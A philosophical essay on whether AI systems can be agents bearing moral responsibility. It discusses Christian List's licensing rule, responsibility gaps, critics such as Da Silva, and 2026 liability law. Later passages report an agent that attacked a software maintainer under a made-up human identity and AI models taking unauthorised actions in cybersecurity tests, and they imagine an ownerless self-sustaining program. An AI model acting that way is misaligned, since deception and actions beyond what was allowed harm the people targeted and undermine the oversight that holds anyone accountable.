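Language models seem closer to being conversable agents, since they can discuss moral reasons at length. But a conversable agent also has to act on the reasons it accepts. Suppose someone tells an AI purchasing agent that its cheapest supplier uses forced labour. If it agrees that this is a strong reason to use another supplier but places the order anyway, it has discussed the reason without responding to it. Companies do this too, but they usually include someone who can be embarrassed into changing the order.

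### Supervenience and causation

Machines have no members, which also affects List's argument that a machine's agency is distinct from human agency. A committee's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, so someone might suspect that they are just the members' attitudes. The theorems about voting help to answer that suspicion, but List concedes that he has no comparable theorem about AI systems.

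He argues that he doesn't need one, since an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on human attitudes. An automated trading system may revise its forecast overnight while its designers and owners are asleep and their opinions stay the same. These people helped cause the system to be as it is, but they don't constitute it. As List puts it, group agents "coalesce out of human agents", while people typically only design AI agents and put them into operation.

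The distinction is sound, and it shows that machines are more independent of particular people than groups are. It doesn't show that machines are agents, because a hurricane's path doesn't supervene on anyone's opinions either. It also doesn't answer the suspicion that a machine's beliefs and goals reduce to its circuits. They plausibly do supervene on the circuits, at least together with the machine's surroundings. List's theorem about groups doesn't cover that kind of reduction, so he has to rely on his general defence of higher-level explanation, which is harder to apply to computers than to brains.

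### Can a designed agent be responsible?

Mäkelä had argued that groups can't be morally responsible because their members always keep control of them. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, concede that this argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, because robots can come to act without continuous human control. They also notice a weakness in the usual objections to machine responsibility. When a critic names a capacity that robots lack, engineers promise to include it in the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots every capacity that moral agency seems to require, even consciousness and emotions, and argue that a robot might still not be responsible because of how it acquired those capacities.

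They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, we can't tell whether an agent is autonomous from its present capacities alone.

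Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. She can't get rid of them or greatly weaken them, and she didn't arrange for this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. Without some built-in objective, such as a reward function to maximise, a robot would do nothing, not even learn. Its engineers choose the objective, and the robot can't drop it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine such a story about a robot.

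An obvious reply is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say, following Mele, that a compelled value need not come from an agent, which makes the line hard to draw. Evolution has given people a fear of suffocation and a love of their children that most could never shed, and nobody thinks that a father who lies to protect his son escapes responsibility because he couldn't help loving him. If only an agent can compel, the values that evolution gave people aren't compelled, but neither are those of AI systems that evolve in an artificial environment without a designer, a possibility that List mentions.

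The claim about reward functions faces the same difficulty as Sarma's argument, because the score used in training doesn't determine how the finished system works. One could investigate whether that system can revise its dispositions in response to reasons. If it can't, the objection still holds, but it would then depend at least as much on the system's present inability to revise them as on its history.

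Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, repeat the argument and extend it to teams of people and machines. They think the machines in such teams can't bear even part of the responsibility. List cites this later paper as a contrary position but does not answer the argument from Mele.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two ways of limiting a person's choice. Suppose a controller secretly ensures that everything Y can do will harm Z. If Y freely decides to steal Z's identity, Y can still be responsible. If the controller instead manipulates Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine resembles the second case, because designers determine what a machine wants as well as what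 it can do.

Founders design companies too, so this argument might excuse companies as well as machines. Courtenage exempts companies from it because their ability to choose supervenes on that of their human members. Mäkelä draws the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. He thinks a group can't be autonomous because its members control it. Courtenage's exemption is plausible when the members are free to rethink what the company is for, but much less so when its rules leave them no say.

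He also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it real freedom. This exception could be important for general-purpose assistants, because their developers can't specify most of what they will be asked to do. A facial recognition program built to pick candidates for promotion, by contrast, has a narrow purpose. But developers may still correct an assistant's conduct in great detail during training, so a broad purpose doesn't guarantee real freedom. It is unclear how abstract a design must be, and people who accept Courtenage's argument could disagree about most of the systems now in use.

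List's own remarks about origins concern a different question, whether a system's designers are responsible for everything it does. He compares designers with parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison shows that designers are not automatically responsible, but it doesn't show that the system is responsible instead. Parents, unlike designers, can't write out a child's values in advance, test the result and start again if they dislike it. A grown child can also reject what the parents taught, as the mercenary does.

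List's conditions for responsibility imply that a responsible agent needn't have controlled its own formation, since they place no requirement on where the agent's values came from, though he never says this outright. He does mention brainwashing, as something that can leave people without the information they need to judge their choices. But Beth may know everything that bears on her choices except how she came to have her values, so List's conditions seem to count her as fully responsible.

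He could accept that verdict. Many people would hesitate to excuse Beth completely if, ten years later, she neglected a student in distress because she wanted to finish a book. Or he could add a condition about the agent's history, since he says his conditions may need fine-tuning. He could require that the agent has had a real chance to reconsider the values it was given. This is more promising than requiring agents to form all their own values, which would rule out every human being because nobody chooses their first ones. Beth has had no such chance, because the brainwashers fixed in advance what she would conclude if she reflected on her values. A machine could meet the condition if its training left the result of such reflection open, though its developers might have good reasons to prevent that.

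## Does calling an AI system an agent let people escape responsibility?

If today's AI systems aren't fit to be held responsible, people have to answer for the harm they do. Many critics fear that calling the systems agents gives those people an excuse. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally required to make good any damage they cause. List quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that manufacturers who wanted this were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

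Something similar has happened with organisations. In the 1980s the International Tin Council, through which states tried to control the tin market, ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the debts were the Council's alone. A firm that expected its trading program to cause losses might likewise turn the program into a legal person and take out the profits, so that the program had no money to compensate anyone it harmed.

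Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, tries to remove this excuse by describing machines as agents that act under human direction and supervision. He grants that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent, since it pursues goals, represents its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people choose its destination and can always stop or update it. He compares this to an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started the robbery and supervises it.

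For Nyholm, then, the practical question is which people are responsible. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. The answers may point to different people. In February 2016 a Google self-driving car hit a bus, and Google admitted it was partly responsible. Three months later a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck, and the crash killed the man inside. Tesla stressed in a statement that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

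Tesla deflected the blame by saying that a human being was in charge, without calling the car an agent. Nyholm's approach supports that answer when the driver really is supervising the car. But a driver who trusts the car may be supervising it only in name. So people can evade responsibility by playing down a machine's independence as well as by exaggerating it.

Nyholm and List disagree less about responsibility than about how to describe machines. Both deny that unpredictability alone is an excuse. Nyholm points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for what it does. He also accepts that nobody might be responsible if people lost control of advanced robots altogether.

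### Responsibility gaps and the three roles

List takes his definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when an entity that can act but can't bear responsibility does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing would be responsible.

Pettit's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level and had terrible safety procedures, yet the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster. If one person had run the ferry so carelessly, we would know whom to blame. But the carelessness was spread across the whole organisation, and the law didn't treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

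We can close such a gap either by holding the entity itself responsible, as List thinks the law should have done with the ferry company, or by finding people who will take full responsibility. But we can't blame a machine merely because nobody else is to blame. As List says, a hurricane may do enormous damage for which no human is responsible, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. A machine would first have to meet his conditions for fitness to be held responsible.

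Holding a machine responsible doesn't excuse anybody else. On List's account, people are responsible for what an AI system does to the extent that they *enact* its decisions, as a knowing and willing operator does; *authorise* its use, as an owner, provider or regulator does; or *design* the system or the policies under which it runs. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour. The doctor who accepted the result, the hospital that bought the program and the company that built it may each bear some responsibility, whether or not we call the program an agent. There is a responsibility gap only if all of them were careful, or if their combined faults don't match the harm.

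List also gives this answer to Sharkey, saying that legal personhood for AI would no more absolve the people involved than a company's legal personhood absolves its directors and managers. That seems right about moral responsibility, but the comparison is less reassuring about the law, because company law deliberately protects some people. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and courts rarely make them pay the company's debts. The legal scholar Antonia Waltermann agrees with List that it is a misconception to reject legal responsibility for AI because people could use it to escape their own. Whether they can, though, depends on who has to pay when the AI system can't, and the three roles don't settle that.

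### The charge of "algorithmic responsibility evasion"

Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran raise this worry about List's account of free will. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that his three conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. If that counts as free will, they say, developers can claim that "the system decided, not us". They call this algorithmic responsibility evasion.

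Calling an AI system an agent would excuse the people behind it only if any agent that decides freely were therefore responsible. List denies this, since he thinks chimpanzees decide freely but are not responsible for what they do. Even if a machine were fully responsible, its designers would still be responsible for their own part.

The two philosophers also misreport List's views on causation and consciousness. They say he treats descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries without causal power, but causal control, one of his three conditions for free will, requires them to have that power. They say he equates free will with access consciousness, roughly the availability of information for reasoning, but his definition of free will does not mention consciousness of any kind.

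Their references to List also look doubtful. They cite two papers by him, *Free will and artificial intelligence* (2023) and *Pragmatic Free Will for AI Systems* (2025), but neither appears in the reference list of List's own 2025 paper on the subject. In that paper, he cites a 2019 book for his earlier, brief discussion of free will in AI.

Their positive proposal is to reserve strong free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. These experiments show how people use the concept, but people could be wrong about what responsibility requires. The demand for revisable goals doesn't depend on the experiments, and List could accept it as an answer to the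 objection that designers fix a machine's goals.

They conclude that, since no current system meets their standard, responsibility for what AI does remains "unequivocally human". This doesn't follow. If a machine can't bear responsibility, only the first part of Himmelreich's definition is met, and it is still an open question whether any human is fully responsible. Refusing to treat the ferry company as a responsible agent didn't make its employees any more responsible.

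### List's licensing rule

List wants to prevent gaps in responsibility, so that nobody can escape punishment by pleading that "the algorithm did it". He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if there are structures to ensure that the system, or at least its legal representatives, can be held responsible for what it does. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and his examples come from transport, medicine, finance and war. The responsible party might also need assets, guarantees or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Under this rule, for example, a hospital couldn't use a diagnostic program until someone had accepted responsibility for it.

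He also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would record a robot's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could work out what led to an accident. This would help show whether an operator, an owner or a designer was at fault.

List suggests strict liability as a fallback where building a responsible machine is unrealistic. Owners or operators would pay for any harm the system caused, even if they had done nothing wrong, which would give them a reason to make it safe and to insure it. He says society must still decide whether systems without at least some moral agency should ever make high-stakes decisions.

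List would grant legal rights to AI systems only where this served beings that matter for their own sake, and in 2021 he suspected it didn't yet. So a manufacturer can't use his account to justify making a robot a legal person merely to limit the manufacturer's losses.

### Da Silva's objections

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022), the legal scholar Michael Da Silva rejects both the demand for moral machines and the transfer of liability. List appears not to have published a reply, though he had already answered part of the criticism in his 2021 paper.

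Da Silva argues that nobody may be able to build a moral machine, and that insisting on one could lead to deaths. Even the best healthcare systems injure and misdiagnose patients. If a diagnostic program makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, banning it is hard to justify, especially when regulators can check its performance and take it off the market. This would be a strong objection to allowing only moral machines, but List would also allow a machine that isn't moral if someone takes responsibility for it, as Da Silva recognises. The objection therefore depends on whether that alternative is acceptable.

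Da Silva thinks it is unfair to make someone fill a responsibility gap. A gap exists only when nobody is fully responsible, so anyone who fills it has to answer for more than they did. The harm could also be enormous, as when a military system strikes the wrong target, whereas familiar cases of strict liability, such as contaminated food, involve less harm. And if society as a whole benefits when AI improves diagnosis, it seems wrong to hold only a few people liable for the harm.

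If the transfer includes blame, he is right. A company can agree to pay for a mistake, but it can't become guilty of one by signing a contract, and List's phrase "full transfer of responsibility" doesn't separate the two. If List means only liability for costs, the objection is weaker. Someone has to bear the cost of a missed tumour, and without any transfer the patient bears it, though the patient is even less responsible than the developer. Developers can also insure themselves and raise their prices, so that everyone who benefits from the program shares the cost.

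Payment doesn't adequately make up for an attack that kills the wrong people. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks it is unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for what a weapon does outside the officer's control. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons for the foreseeable future. In the military case, List could accept Da Silva's point about unfairness and treat it as a reason not to grant the licence.

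Da Silva also thinks the comparison with firms fails where List's argument most depends on it. A firm consists of its members, some of whom have accepted positions that carry extra responsibility. Nobody has that relation to an AI system. A program that keeps learning after its sale may change in ways that its developers no longer see and the hospital doesn't notice. We could hold its manufacturer liable, but then we would be applying company law, and the comparison between AI and group agents would add nothing.

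List accepts the premise, since he draws the same contrast himself. The conclusion also seems largely right about commercial systems, which belong to companies. But it weakens List's comparison more than his rule. The rule would require someone to accept liability before anyone used a program, whereas company law usually lets a firm sell the program first and argue about liability later.

In a footnote, List also mentions an anonymous referee's suggestion that someone who deploys an AI system for their own purposes could be liable for what it does, just as employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit while doing their work. For the deployer to be liable, the system would only have to act unreasonably by an objective standard, so it wouldn't need to be a moral agent. List doesn't develop the idea.

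Da Silva proposes no-fault insurance for medicine. A fund would pay every patient whom medical AI harmed, and nobody would be liable for harm they weren't responsible for. He says this produces the outcome List wants, but List wants someone to answer for the decision as well as compensation for victims. If a fund had paid the families of the ferry's passengers, the company would still not have had to justify its procedures. Developers might also take less care if they paid the same contribution whatever happened, though the fund could charge more to firms whose products did more harm.

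Still, when a program makes a rare mistake despite everyone's care, insurance and a watchful regulator may be all we can reasonably ask for. Da Silva needs only one such case to show that List's rule shouldn't apply to every high-stakes setting.

### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have so far tried to keep people liable without settling whether AI systems are agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, even if it did. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so a careful developer may win and leave the victim without compensation.

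The European Union never created electronic persons. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, even if they weren't careless. They can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or learning under their control, which partly addresses Da Silva's worry about programs that change. But the directive covers only harm caused by a defect, so it is narrower than List's strict liability for any harm.

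Idaho and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's law, the first of its kind, also covers animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Such bans prevent the manoeuvre Sharkey feared, but they also stop lawmakers from using personhood where it might help victims. Fear of evasion may not be the main reason for the bans. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a *California Law Review* study drawing on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators used genetics as the measure of a legal person. List's test is whether personhood would serve those who matter, which depends on its consequences and not on what the system is made of.

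### Machines without an owner

California's law and the European directive help only if the victim can find someone to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to hold responsible. List's rule would also help little, since the program could outlast the person who had accepted responsibility for it.

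Something close to this has already happened. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw that attacked the maintainer of a software project after the maintainer rejected its contribution. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The agent would have been easy to blame because it was the only visible culprit, but the paper points out that an AI system can't go to prison or feel remorse.

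Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could still act against such a system. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owners don't appear. A court could similarly seize an AI system's money or stop its software from running. For systems with owners, they suggest requiring registered capital or insurance, like the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with. But Roman law capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund, and a similar cap could let the owners of AI systems escape liability for larger losses.

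Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, tries to avoid that danger by placing each company through which an AI system operates under a human-controlled holding company that is ultimately liable. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 2017 that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility. A liable holding company addresses much of that worry if it has enough money. But this arrangement relies on an identifiable owner, so it doesn't help with a program that has none.

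Fourie argues that the law may need to recognise some AI systems as legal agents even if they aren't moral agents. He draws on the 2026 cybersecurity tests, in which AI models took unauthorised actions that nobody has attributed to a particular person or company. He wants this legal recognition to add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. However, the incidents are imperfect evidence of a gap in responsibility, because known organisations built the models and set up the tests. On List's account, these organisations may be responsible because they designed or authorised what was running, even though nobody has yet said so.
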